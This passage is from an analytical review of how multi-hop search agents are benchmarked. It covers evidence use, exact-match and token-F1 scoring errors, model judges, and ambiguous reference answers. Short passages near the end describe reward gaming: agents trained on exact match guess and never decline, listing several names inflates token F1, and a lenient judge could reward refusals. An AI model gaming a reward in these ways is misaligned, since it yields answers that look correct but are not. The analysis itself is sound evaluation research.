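The use score and the declining score are both harmonic means of precision and recall, like token F1. The use score is high if the agent answers correctly whenever it has the evidence and rarely answers without it. The declining score is high if the agent declines to answer when it lacks evidence, and only then.

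The table gives results, in percent, for nine of the models. All date from 2025, so newer models may do better. Each model could make up to 40 searches or page visits and had a context window of 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Complete evidence | Use score | Declining score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 49.4 | 9.4 | 56.0 |
| o3 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 3.3 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 49.6 | 8.9 | 50.5 |
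| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 48.5 | 28.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.5 | 44.2 | 34.6 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5 | 24.2 | 6.6 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 20.0 |
| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 54.5 | 19.5 | 54.0 | 13.5 |

Qwen3-235B had complete evidence about as often as Grok-4 but gave fewer than half as many right answers, so its main problem was using the evidence. A better search engine probably wouldn't have helped it much. Doubao 1.6 Flash had the best score of all 25 models for declining to answer but nearly the lowest accuracy, so declining well isn't enough to make an agent useful.

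Song and colleagues also calculate a "generation score" by averaging the use and declining scores and multiplying the result by the share of questions with complete evidence. They conclude that using evidence is the bottleneck because GPT-5 had complete evidence for 79% of questions but a generation score of 23%. But the two figures are not on the same scale. If GPT-5 had correctly answered every question for which it had complete evidence and guessed at the rest, its declining score would have been zero and its generation score only about 35%.

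### Right and wrong answers behind the scores

The published scores imply the following counts for three of the models.

| | o3-Pro | GPT-5 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete evidence** | **142** | **158** | **148** |
| Right | 83 | 88 | 84 |
| Wrong | 56 | 69 | 34 |
| Declined | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| **Incomplete evidence** | **58** | **42** | **52** |
| Right | 29 | 13 | 17 |
| Wrong | 26 | 27 | 16 |
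| Declined | 3 | 2 | 19 |

GPT-5 and Grok-4 both got 101 of 200 questions right, but GPT-5 gave 96 wrong answers and Grok-4 gave 50. Most users would prefer Grok-4, even though the two have the same final accuracy score. Grok-4 was too cautious, though, since it had complete evidence for 30 of the 49 questions it declined.

The counts also support the claim that models often fail to use the evidence they have. All three got only 56% to 58% of questions right when they had complete evidence. "Complete" is too strong, though, because a model that opened a page may have overlooked the relevant sentence. A model may also know a fact when asked about it directly but not think of it during a search, much as models without search fail to combine facts they know.

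The researchers gave each model the question again with only the relevant evidence it had read. If it then answered correctly, other material from its search had probably misled it. If it still failed, it hadn't combined that evidence with what it knew, which the researchers call forgetting. On average across all the models, forgetting was about 10 points more common than being misled. The strongest models showed the opposite pattern, with GPT-5 having a rate of 32.9% for being misled and 17.7% for forgetting.

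In the logs, some models found that Chad was Kane's brother, then declared the search hopeless without opening Chad's page. Others searched again for people they had already found.

Better record-keeping may help agents use the evidence they find. The researchers built an agent on DeepSeek-R1 that stores each piece of evidence under a number and must cite those numbers to support its answer. This method left the share of questions with complete evidence at 61.5% but raised the number of correct answers from 40 to 50 out of 200. With a later version of DeepSeek-R1, it raised both figures.

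### When an agent should decline

The declining score counts every answer given without complete evidence as a mistake, even if the answer is right. o3-Pro was right on 29 of 58 such questions, nearly as high a rate as with complete evidence. It may have known facts that the short test sentences missed, made good inferences, or guessed well. If it had declined all 58, its declining score would have risen, but its users would have lost 29 right answers while being spared 26 wrong ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

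Searching can also make an agent less likely to decline to answer. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) includes a question that wrongly assumes the retired athlete Bo Jackson still plays for a professional team. The model Kimi-K2.5 identified the false assumption and declined when it answered without search, but with search it treated the retrieved pages as evidence that Jackson was still playing.

### Wrong answers with complete evidence on MuSiQue

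Researchers can make a similar division on older datasets that label the needed passages. In *PRISM*, Nahid and Rafiei (2025) had GPT-4o split each question into sub-questions and select passages from the supplied set. A further step looked for passages that the first selection had missed, and GPT-4o then answered from the selected evidence. For about 54% of its wrong answers on MuSiQue, GPT-4o had selected every needed passage, compared with 37% on HotpotQA and 33% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

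A share of errors depends on how often each situation arises, so it doesn't show that using evidence was a slightly bigger problem on MuSiQue than finding it. The published percentages fit these counts for 263 questions, although Nahid and Rafiei describe a sample of 500.

| Passages selected | Questions | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that were needed | 164 | 67 | 97 | 59% |
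| At least one missing | 99 | 15 | 84 | 85% |

More errors occurred with complete evidence than with a passage missing, partly because complete evidence was more common. But the error rate was much higher when a passage was missing. Some of that difference may come from the questions, since those with hard-to-find passages are probably harder in other ways too.

A better test is to give the model perfect evidence for every question. When Nahid and Rafiei did this, GPT-4o's exact-match score on MuSiQue was 38.78%, only about eight points above the 31.17% it got with the passages it had selected, so better selection could have fixed only a small part of the problem. With all 20 supplied passages, including the ones it needed, GPT-4o scored 19.77%, so the irrelevant passages roughly halved its score compared with perfect evidence. WebDetective's test with clean evidence suggests that GPT-5 also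 struggles to use the evidence it is given.

Some of the 97 errors are probably not failures of reasoning, because exact match rejects correct answers in an unexpected form and some MuSiQue questions are faulty. When Tao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and five other models all the passages for a small, checked set of MuSiQue questions, a model judge accepted 65.5% of the answers. The questions and prompts were different, but the gap between 65.5% and 19.77% is large enough to suggest that scoring has a large effect.

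Nahid and Rafiei also inspected 100 failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and attributed only 8% to badly chosen sub-questions, but You et al. traced the vast majority of failures to a wrong initial plan. The test settings probably explain much of the difference. A model given all the passages can notice the right one despite a poor plan, while a search agent may never retrieve it.

### Finding one needed page and finding them all

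*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reported a larger gap between finding evidence and answering. It tested Sieve, an agent that sets strict conditions on the pages a search may return, looks at their section headings, and opens only the sections it selects. The table shows results on MuSiQue, using a collection of 16,583 Wikipedia pages. Dense search ranks pages by similarity of meaning instead of shared words.

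| Method | At least one needed page found | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| One keyword search | 66.0% | 7.8% |
| One dense search | 82.6% | 11.0% |
| Agent searching the raw files | 93.2% | 26.9% |
| Sieve, dense ranking | 95.8% | 28.2% |
| Sieve, keyword and dense ranking | 95.4% | 29.2% |

A single dense search found at least one needed page for 82.6% of questions but led to a right answer for only 11.0%. Some of this gap probably reflects missing evidence rather than a failure to use it, because every MuSiQue question needs at least two facts. If a search were equally likely to find each of two pages, independently of the other, an 82.6% chance of finding at least one would mean only a 34% chance of finding both. For four pages, the chance of finding them all would be below 2%. Real searches aren't independent, but finding one needed page is clearly a poor measure of finding them all.

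The same point partly explains why repeated searching helps. Compared with one dense search, Sieve with dense ranking raised the first measure by only 13 points but more than doubled the exact-match score. It probably found many of the second, third and fourth pages, which the first measure does not count.

Wang and colleagues sort failures into three groups. In a retrieval failure, no needed page appears in the results. In a selection failure, at least one appears but the agent opens none of them. In a synthesis failure, the agent opens at least one and still answers incorrectly. Synthesis failures occurred on 48% to 60% of all questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and the researchers conclude that agents mainly need to get better at extracting and combining evidence on these two datasets.

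That conclusion goes too far, because an agent that opens the first page of a four-hop question and never finds the other three counts as a synthesis failure. The synthesis figure therefore includes many failed searches that the retrieval figure leaves out. A diagnosis of retrieval failure is more convincing when such failures are common, as on the researchers' version of BrowseComp-Plus, where the agents found no needed page for 43% to 47% of questions.

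An agent can find every labelled page and still lack a fact it needs, because some labelled passages don't contain the needed fact. Mo and colleagues found such passages in MuSiQue.

Strict scoring widens the gap further. On You and colleagues' two-hop questions with ordered steps, switching from exact match to a model judge raises GPT-5's score from 48.4% to 70.0%. Some of the apparent failures to use evidence in Wang and colleagues' results are likewise probably correct answers that exact match rejected.

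### Are questions without hints realistic?

WebDetective's questions are worded more naturally than those in most multi-hop datasets. Someone might well ask who Kane Cornes's father is, but hardly anyone would ask for the husband of his brother's stepmother. The encyclopedia is unnatural, though, because it leaves out a fact that a real page would include. Real searches sometimes run into such gaps, for example when no page states a family relationship directly, but an agent's score on WebDetective doesn't show how often it would succeed on everyday questions.

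Questions that spell out a path or describe a target are also useful. People who can't remember a film's name often describe it by several details, much as BrowseComp questions do.

Removing the direct fact can also make the answer less certain. The husband of a brother's stepmother is usually one's father, but not if the brother is a half-brother with a different father, or if the stepmother has remarried. An agent might reasonably decline to answer, and WebDetective would count that as too cautious.

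Song and colleagues conclude that current systems are good at following a given path but bad at discovering one. Their results don't show this directly, because they report no scores for the same questions with the path spelled out. If the models did just as badly with the path spelled out, in the same altered Wikipedia, the missing hints would not be the cause of their poor performance.

### Routes the designers did not foresee

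Scoring against one expected path can lower an agent's score even when it reaches the answer by another valid path. One WebDetective question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The expected path goes from the novel that inspired the title to a single by the band Belle and Sebastian, then to the album. An agent could instead go from the novel to the band and find the album in the band's discography.

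Song and colleagues allow for this by having a language model read everything the agent opened. If the model can answer the question from that material, they count the evidence as complete. They also calculate a search score, which gives an agent credit for a right answer it reached partly from memory, as long as it searched and took no more steps than the expected path.

It isn't clear how much the first allowance affects the published results. An earlier version of Song, Liu and colleagues' *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) describes only one valid path per question and no credit for others, yet the scores for the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models are identical in both versions. Either no alternative route changed a score, or the researchers didn't recalculate the table. The album example suggests that they didn't hide every name, because under their rule only the single's page should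 have mentioned the album.

The search score is the share of questions with complete evidence plus extra credit, so it can't be lower than that share. But DeepSeek-V3.1 has a reported search score of 56.5% and complete evidence on 61.5% of questions, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

These doubts matter most for right answers with supposedly incomplete evidence. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, got 24% of the questions right but had complete evidence for only 16%. At least a third of its right answers must have come from guesses, from knowledge the tests missed, or from routes the scoring didn't recognize.

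Researchers can check a diagnosis more directly by causing the failure themselves. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) takes three-hop MuSiQue questions that an agent answered correctly, then removes the search results at one chosen hop or replaces them with irrelevant, outdated or false evidence. Because the experimenters know which hop they altered, they can test whether a diagnostic method finds it. Some of their methods checked only the first two hops, so they could not find a fault at the third.

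## Exact match on Natural Questions: right answers marked wrong

In 2023, two groups of researchers graded answers by hand, mostly on the single-hop dataset Natural Questions, to measure how often exact match rejects correct ones. The systems they tested are out of date, but developers still use exact match to test and train search agents.

### Re-marking the answers of 12 systems

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, collected answers from 12 systems to a random 301 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions. Ten systems searched Wikipedia and gave short answers. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that answered from memory. One was given only the question, and the other was first given 64 example questions with their answers.

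Two of the researchers judged each of the 1,490 distinct answers. They could use a search engine but didn't know which system had given an answer or whether it was a reference answer. A third person settled the 202 answers on which they disagreed. The team then added the accepted answers to the reference lists and rescored the systems. The table gives results for six of the 12 systems, in percent.

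| System | Exact match | Marked by people | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 71.4 | 58.8 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 75.8 | 41.9 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 12.9 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 73.1 | 22.3 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 18.6 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | 19.9 |

Human marking raised scores by an average of 24 points and moved InstructGPT with examples from 11th place to first. With 301 questions, each score has a margin of error of about five points, so InstructGPT's lead over EMDR² could be luck, but the margin is too small to explain its rise from 11th place. The ten short-answer systems also gained 13 to 22 points, so the problem wasn't limited to models that answer in full sentences.

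The two InstructGPT rows show that seeing 64 examples raised the model's exact-match score by 21.3 points but its score from human markers by only 4.4. The model mainly learned the format of Natural Questions answers from the examples, much as a search agent does from exact-match training.

### Why right answers did not match

People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as a reference answer but used different wording, as in the first three rows of the table.

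| Difference | Share of the 493 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another form of a name | 9.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| A few words more or less | 11.4% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
| The answer inside a sentence | 10.1% | "1995" and "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" |
| Level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
| Questions with a list or several parts as the answer | 20.6% | Strict nature reserves in the Philippines, of which the dataset lists only six |
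| Ambiguous question or wrong reference answer | 14% | "K'iche" stored as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the right answer is "Mestizos" |

Some reference answers have gone out of date since the dataset was built. One question asks when the next episode of the TV series *iZombie* airs, and the markers accepted two different dates in 2018. The series ended in 2019, so a search agent that reports this today is right but scores zero.

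Numbers and dates are also hard to mark. The human markers treated "about 3.99 degrees" as equivalent to "3.97 degrees", and "the 16th century" to "1524". Other people might reject the second pair, so the human scores depend partly on how lenient the markers were.

An older remedy is to store a pattern that accepts several forms of an answer. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on 444 questions from CuratedTREC, a dataset with such patterns. Pattern matching scored seven systems an average of 9.9 points lower than human markers did, less than half the shortfall of exact match on Natural Questions. The comparison is rough because the questions and the set of systems were different. Pattern matching also requires someone to write a pattern for every question.

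### Five systems on two single-hop datasets

The second study, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), produced EVOUNA, a larger collection of hand-marked answers. It covers five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. The researchers first removed questions whose answers change over time and some with badly faulty reference answers.

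The researchers scored the short answers of one system, DPR + FiD, by ordinary exact match. The other four systems wrote longer answers, so the researchers only checked whether the text contained a reference answer. The table gives the string-matching scores and human marks in percent.

| System | Natural Questions, strings | Natural Questions, people | TriviaQA, strings | TriviaQA, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
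| DPR + FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that human evaluation and string matching produce very different rankings of the systems. In these figures, though, the only change is that ChatGPT-3.5 overtakes DPR + FiD on Natural Questions, while the order on TriviaQA stays the same.

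Another table in the paper shows a larger change in the ranking, but its human-judged score of 70.3% for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions can't be right. It is 19.6 points above the string-matching score of 50.7%. The paper reports that string matching agreed with people on 84.8% of GPT-3.5's answers, so the two scores can differ by at most 15.2 points. The 65.5% in the table above is consistent with that agreement rate.

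String matching understated scores by 10 to 17 points on Natural Questions and by 7 to 8 points on TriviaQA. Both datasets are single-hop, so the number of hops can't explain the difference. The error is probably smaller on TriviaQA because that dataset lists more alternative names for each answer.

### Wrong answers with a high token F1

Token F1 is less strict, but it gives some wrong answers high scores. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried it on seven short test cases in *MAGMA*, a paper about memory for agents that hold long conversations. An answer that wrongly said "not compatible" instead of "compatible" scored 0.857, and one that named John instead of Sarah scored 0.750. Right answers that used a synonym or a different time format scored zero.

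F1 can give a high score to an answer that means the opposite of the reference. Suppose the reference answer is "The system is compatible" and the agent writes "The system is not compatible". Clean-up removes "the", leaving three words in the reference and four in the answer. Three words match, so F1 is $2 \times 3/(3+4) = 0.857$.

The researchers picked these cases to show the measure's faults, so the cases don't show how common such errors are. Token F1 matched people's ranking of Kamalloo and colleagues' 12 systems slightly better than exact match did, but both rank correlations were weak, at 0.37 for token F1 and 0.23 for exact match (1 means the same order).

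### Effects on the gap between single-hop and multi-hop scores

Neither 2023 study included a multi-hop dataset, and Kamalloo and colleagues say multi-hop questions need a similar study. Simple algebra still helps show the likely effects. If an agent answers a share $A$ of questions correctly, and exact match accepts a share $m$ of those answers, its score is about $mA$.

Suppose an agent gets 80% of single-hop and 60% of multi-hop questions right, a gap of 20 points.

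| Share of right answers accepted | Single-hop score | Multi-hop score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on both kinds | 64 | 48 | 16 |
| 90% on single-hop, 70% on multi-hop | 72 | 42 | 30 |
| 70% on single-hop, 90% on multi-hop | 56 | 54 | 2 |

Exact match can therefore widen the gap or almost remove it, depending on how many right answers it accepts in each dataset. TriviaQA and PopQA, which are single-hop, store lists of accepted answers that often include alternative names, while HotpotQA stores one answer per question. Exact match should therefore reject more right answers on HotpotQA. But HotpotQA also has comparison questions, and an answer of "yes" or "no" leaves little room for different wording.

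Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, found another cause of mismatches in the multi-hop sets HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where some reference answers begin with a preposition that right answers leave out. Checking whether the reference appears inside the agent's answer wouldn't fix this, because the reference is longer.

Exact match also distorts the $p^k$ prediction of multi-hop scores, because only the last answer in the chain has to match a reference answer. If $p$ is the single-hop score and wording costs the agent the same share $1-m$ on both kinds of question, the expected score on a $k$-hop question is

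$$m\left(\frac{p}{m}\right)^k = \frac{p^k}{m^{k-1}}.$$

Search-R1 averaged 52.5% on the single-hop sets, which predicts a score of 28% on two-hop questions if exact match accepts every right answer. If it accepts only 80% of them, the prediction rises to 34%. If about a third of HotpotQA's questions also need only one fact, as in Min and colleagues' sample, the prediction rises to about 41%, close to the 43.3% that Search-R1 scored. The 80% is a guess based on the Natural Questions studies, but the calculation suggests that scoring errors and questions that need only one fact could together explain most of the gap between 28% and 43.3%.

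### The same systems scored two ways

Jiang and colleagues scored five memory systems by both a model judge and token F1, on 841 single-hop and 282 multi-hop questions about long conversations. Using both metrics directly tests whether the choice of metric changes the gap between single-hop and multi-hop scores, though they didn't report exact match and the systems searched past conversations instead of Wikipedia. The last two columns give the multi-hop score as a percentage of the single-hop score.

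| System | Judge, single-hop | Judge, multi-hop | F1, single-hop | F1, multi-hop | Multi-hop share, judge | Multi-hop share, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0.630 | 0.468 | 0.229 | 0.182 | 74% | 79% |
| A-MEM | 0.653 | 0.495 | 0.174 | 0.128 | 76% | 74% |
| MemoryOS | 0.674 | 0.552 | 0.493 | 0.365 | 82% | 74% |
| Nemori | 0.764 | 0.569 | 0.548 | 0.363 | 74% | 66% |
| MAGMA | 0.776 | 0.528 | 0.551 | 0.264 | 68% | 48% |

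Token F1 makes multi-hop performance look relatively worse for four of the five systems, and much worse for MAGMA. The prompts may explain MAGMA's result. The model is told to return the exact fact without explanation on single-hop questions, but to connect related facts on multi-hop questions. If this produces longer multi-hop answers, the extra words will lower their token F1 scores.

The judge is also an imperfect standard, because it was GPT-4o-mini, the same model that wrote all the answers, and it could award partial credit. Even so, the results show that changing the metric can affect scores on single-hop and multi-hop questions differently, and by different amounts for different systems.

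### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Even a correct score doesn't show how the agent reached its answer. An agent may misidentify the first president of Namibia and still correctly name his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba, perhaps from memory. Both exact match and a model judge that sees only the final answer would give it full marks. Shin and colleagues' results on four-hop questions suggest that this is common.

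Asking the same question in several forms makes final answers more informative. *OMHBench* (Kim, Bang and colleagues, 2025) contains three-step questions whose facts are spread over a text, an image and a speech recording. Each question has six versions, which use the same facts but vary the medium used at each step. On the simpler half of the benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 78.3% by exact match, but it got all six versions right for only 32.2% of questions. A single right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can carry out the steps reliably. Much of the gap between the two scores comes from speech, because the model did far worse when the last fact it needed was in the recording.

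### Model judges and their errors

A model judge gets the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and decides whether the agent's answer is right. It can recognize that "B. R. Ambedkar" is Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar without a stored list of names. When Kamalloo and colleagues used models as judges, InstructGPT rejected only 149 of the 493 right answers that exact match had rejected, and GPT-4 rejected 137.

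But the judges also accepted wrong answers. When prompted without examples, InstructGPT gave 47 wrong answers containing claims that the researchers couldn't support from any source. InstructGPT accepted 30 of these when judging its own answers, and GPT-4 accepted nine. As a result, InstructGPT gave itself a score of 77.1%, compared with 71.4% from people.

Long answers were also harder for GPT-3.5 to judge in EVOUNA. It agreed with people on 93.6% of the short answers from DPR + FiD but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's longer ones. People accepted 79.9% of Bing Chat's answers, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often than GPT-3.5 did. In one case, GPT-3.5 accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal, although the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

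Simple agreement is therefore a poor measure of a judge. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from how often the judge and the people each give each verdict. A judge that accepts everything has a kappa of zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models and found that 85% agreement on one benchmark corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48.

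Norman and colleagues mostly asked the judges to choose the better of two answers, which differs from checking one answer against a reference. Their results still show how much the choice of judge matters. On a benchmark labeled for objective correctness, agreement with the labels ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They also found that a judge can be consistent and still biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts in repeated tests, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would choose it half the time. Position doesn't matter when there is only one answer to mark, but a judge may accept long answers or refusals just as consistently.

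Other judges are inconsistent. Behnam and Wang had a model judge mark the same 50 answers 20 times with its randomness setting at zero. The score ranged from 0.30 to 0.38, or 15 to 19 accepted answers. This random variation should shrink on a larger test set, but any systematic error will remain.

Their judge also marked refusals to answer as correct. Refusals made up between 11% and 65% of the answers it accepted, depending on the method for choosing what an agent should remember. These shares don't show how often the judge accepted a refusal. A method that retrieved nothing, leaving the agent to refuse, could therefore score well. When the researchers corrected for this, the ranking of the methods on one benchmark reversed, and they decided to report only exact match and token F1.

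### Where exact match works well

Exact match always gives the same answers the same score, and it doesn't depend on a judge model that a company might withdraw. It is also free, although a judge costs little for a single test. The seven usual test sets have nearly 52,000 questions. At 200 tokens per question and the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues list, a judge would cost about $2 to $52 to read them all, plus the cost of generating its verdicts.

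Exact match works best on datasets whose answers have only one natural form. In OMHBench, every reference answer is a positive integer. Kim and colleagues scored 600 answers from Gemini 3 Flash by exact match, with human markers, and with four model judges. Every method gave 72.7% on the simpler half of the benchmark and 45.7% on the harder half. These were three-step questions, so exact match can work well on multi-hop questions if the wording of the answer isn't in doubt.

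In *ReCoQA*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with questions about buying homes in China. For each of four models, the exact-match and judge scores differed by no more than 0.31 percentage points. But scores this close can still include errors that cancel out. The judge rejected some correct lists because the items were in a different order, and it accepted some lists as answers to "how many" questions that called for a number. Zhang and colleagues consider exact match the more reliable measure for their dataset.

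Questions with numerical answers would make search agents easier to score, but they would leave out many of the things people search for, such as names, places and explanations.

### Exact match as a training reward

A scoring error in a test affects only the agent's score, but in training with an exact-match reward, like Search-R1's, it also changes how the agent behaves.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a question under GRPO, a training method that compares attempts at the same question. All five find the right date, but two write "July 4, 1960", which matches the reference, and three write "1960". The first two get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. Training then makes the first two attempts more likely and the other three less likely, including any good searches in those three. If all five write "1960", every reward is 0, and the agent learns nothing from having found the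 answer.

The agent therefore learns the form of the dataset's answers as well as how to search. This isn't entirely bad, since users often want a short answer. Worse, exact match gives zero to both a wrong answer and an admission that the agent doesn't know. Guessing can never lower the reward, which may be why Search-R1 never declined to answer in Rousseau and colleagues' tests, even when every document was false.

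Rewards looser than exact match are easier to exploit. Suppose an agent rates Sam Nujoma and Hifikepunye Pohamba as equally likely to be the answer. If it picks one, its expected token F1 is 0.5. If it lists both, two of its four words match the two-word reference, so it gets 0.67 whichever name is correct. A check for whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer would give it full marks. Exact match would give it zero, so the agent has to choose one name.

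A model judge can reward a right answer in any wording, but an agent trained on its verdicts may learn to exploit its mistakes. An agent trained with the judge in Behnam and Wang's study, for example, could have been rewarded for refusing to answer.

### Sending only non-matching answers to a judge

Exact match and model judges make different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them by first accepting every exact match, then sending the remaining answers to a judge. Kamalloo and colleagues found that InstructGPT rejected only two right answers that exact match had accepted, so there is little to gain from having a judge check the matches too.

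For R2-D2, this would have left 142 of the 301 answers for the judge. The other 159 would get the same mark every time, which would reduce the random variation in the total score. A separate rule could mark refusals wrong before they reach the judge, except on questions that have no answer.

A combined score can't be lower than the exact-match score. It counts right answers that exact match rejects, but it also counts wrong answers that match a faulty reference or that the judge mistakenly accepts. The judge will make this mistake most often with agents that write long answers.

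Researchers could grade a sample of rejected answers by hand to check how much wrongly rejected answers affect the comparison between single-hop and multi-hop questions. With 200 rejected answers to each type of question from the same agent, they could estimate the share for each type that was actually right to within about seven percentage points.

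## A2Search: questions with more than one right answer

A model judge that compares answers with a reference can accept the reference answer in unexpected wording, but it will still reject a different answer that is also right. *CondAmbigQA* (2025) gives a single-hop example, "When did the US leave the gold standard?" The government stopped exchanging dollars for gold at home in 1933, dropped the legal requirement to back the currency with gold reserves in 1968, and ended international convertibility in 1971. If a dataset stores only 1971, even a perfect judge would mark 1933 wrong.

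### How an ambiguous step changes the final answer

Any step of a multi-hop question can be ambiguous. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, discusses a MuSiQue question about who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, recorded for Warner Bros. Records until 1981 and signed with Columbia Records in 1986. Warner Music Group owns Warner Bros. Records and Sony Music Entertainment owns Columbia, but MuSiQue lists only Warner as the answer.

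An agent that chooses Columbia and then names Sony scores zero, although it has made no mistake at any step. Sony is arguably the better answer, because Crowell had already moved to Columbia when the song came out in 1992. The problem probably comes from joining single-hop questions. A question about Crowell's label has one answer if it comes with a paragraph about his early albums, but the joined question leaves that paragraph out.

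An early choice can also hide a later ambiguity. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) asks for the best-selling pickup from the company that makes the "Mustang". The Mustang could be Ford's car, in which case the pickup is a truck, or Fender's guitar, in which case the pickup is the part that senses the strings. An agent that settles on Ford after its first search has no reason to notice that "pickup" has a second meaning.

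### Finding the other answers

Zhang and colleagues looked for such answers in 49,938 training questions from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and Natural Questions.

1. Five search agents, two versions of ReSearch and three of Search-R1, each made 16 attempts at every question, or about 4 million attempts in all.
2. A model judge removed answers that meant the same as the reference. The researchers also dropped an agent's attempts at a question if none of them reached the reference answer, since that agent probably couldn't solve it. After they removed duplicates, 208,829 attempts remained.
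3. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini) read each attempt and judged whether the search results supported its answer. The researchers kept the 19,529 attempts that at least three of the four accepted.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "five" and "5".

The procedure found at least one alternative answer for 19.0% of the questions.

Two of the researchers checked random samples of 100 accepted answers. They agreed that the answer was valid in 64% of cases when one model's approval was enough, 79% with two, 96% with three and 99% with all four. Requiring all four would have halved the number of attempts kept, so they required three.

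The 96% figure has a margin of error of about four points, and the two judges were testing their own method. The figure measures only whether accepted answers were valid, not how many valid answers the procedure missed.

One of the paper's examples looks doubtful to me. A MuSiQue question asks who described the most influential figure in Islamic philosophy as one of the greatest thinkers. The reference answer is George Sarton, who said this of Avicenna. The trained agent added Oliver Leaman, who called Mulla Sadra arguably the most influential Muslim philosopher of the last four centuries. But nothing the agent retrieved shows Leaman calling Mulla Sadra one of the greatest thinkers, and one passage says Avicenna is regarded as Islam's most influential philosopher.

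In other examples, the added answer differs from the reference mainly in its level of detail. For the place where the husband of Hayranidil Kadın died, 2WikiMultihopQA gives Constantinople, and the agent added Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. A lenient judge might accept the palace, so this fault isn't always clearly distinct from a difference in wording.

### How often the test questions have another answer

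The researchers ran the same checks on attempts at the seven usual test sets.

| Test set | Kind | Questions with a valid alternative |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | 19.7% |
| PopQA | Single-hop | 14.7% |
| Natural Questions | Single-hop | 12.7% |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 11.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Multi-hop | 8.6% |
| Bamboogle | Multi-hop | 8.0% |
| TriviaQA | Single-hop | 7.0% |

MuSiQue has the highest rate, followed by two single-hop sets. The average is 11.5% for the single-hop sets and 11.9% for the multi-hop ones. This fault probably adds little to the overall gap between single-hop and multi-hop scores, unless the procedure misses far more alternatives on one kind of question than on the other. It matters more on MuSiQue.

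If the share of questions with a second valid answer depended only on the number of hops, it would rise with each hop. At Natural Questions' rate of 12.7% per hop, 24% of two-hop questions and 42% of four-hop questions would have a second valid answer. The rates for all four multi-hop sets are below 24%. This may be because different paths can lead to the same answer, as they would if one company owned both of Crowell's labels, and because a further clue in the question can rule out a path. The second step of the procedure may also miss alternatives on hard questions, because it discards an agent's attempts when the agent never finds the reference answer.

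In MuSiQue, ambiguous questions seem to have more hops. Park and colleagues had four models label training questions as ambiguous or not, then compared 1,000 questions from each group. The ambiguous ones averaged 2.44 hops and the others 2.07.

However, the models judged the wording of the question, and an ambiguous question can still have only one answer. For example, a question about Antarctica's northern border can be read using two definitions of the border, but both gave 60° south. A longer question also contains more phrases that a model could call ambiguous.

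Real users' questions show the opposite pattern. Park and colleagues also classified 2,085 questions from a large collection of chatbot conversations, and their counts imply that 70% of the single-hop questions were ambiguous, compared with 43% of the multi-hop ones. (Their text gives 17.7% as the share of multi-hop questions, but that figure includes only the unambiguous ones. The full share is 31.0%.) People may leave more unsaid in a short question than in one that spells out several steps.

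### Scoring a list of answers

An agent that finds two right answers needs a score that allows it to give both. Zhang and colleagues use answer-level F1, which works like token F1 but counts whole answers instead of words. If the agent gives $n$ answers, the dataset stores $m$ reference answers and $h$ of those references have a match in the agent's list, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{n + m}.$$

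Here are the scores for several responses to the Crowell question, first with both owners stored as references and then with only Warner, as in MuSiQue.

| Agent's answers | Warner and Sony stored | Only Warner stored |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | 0.67 | 1 |
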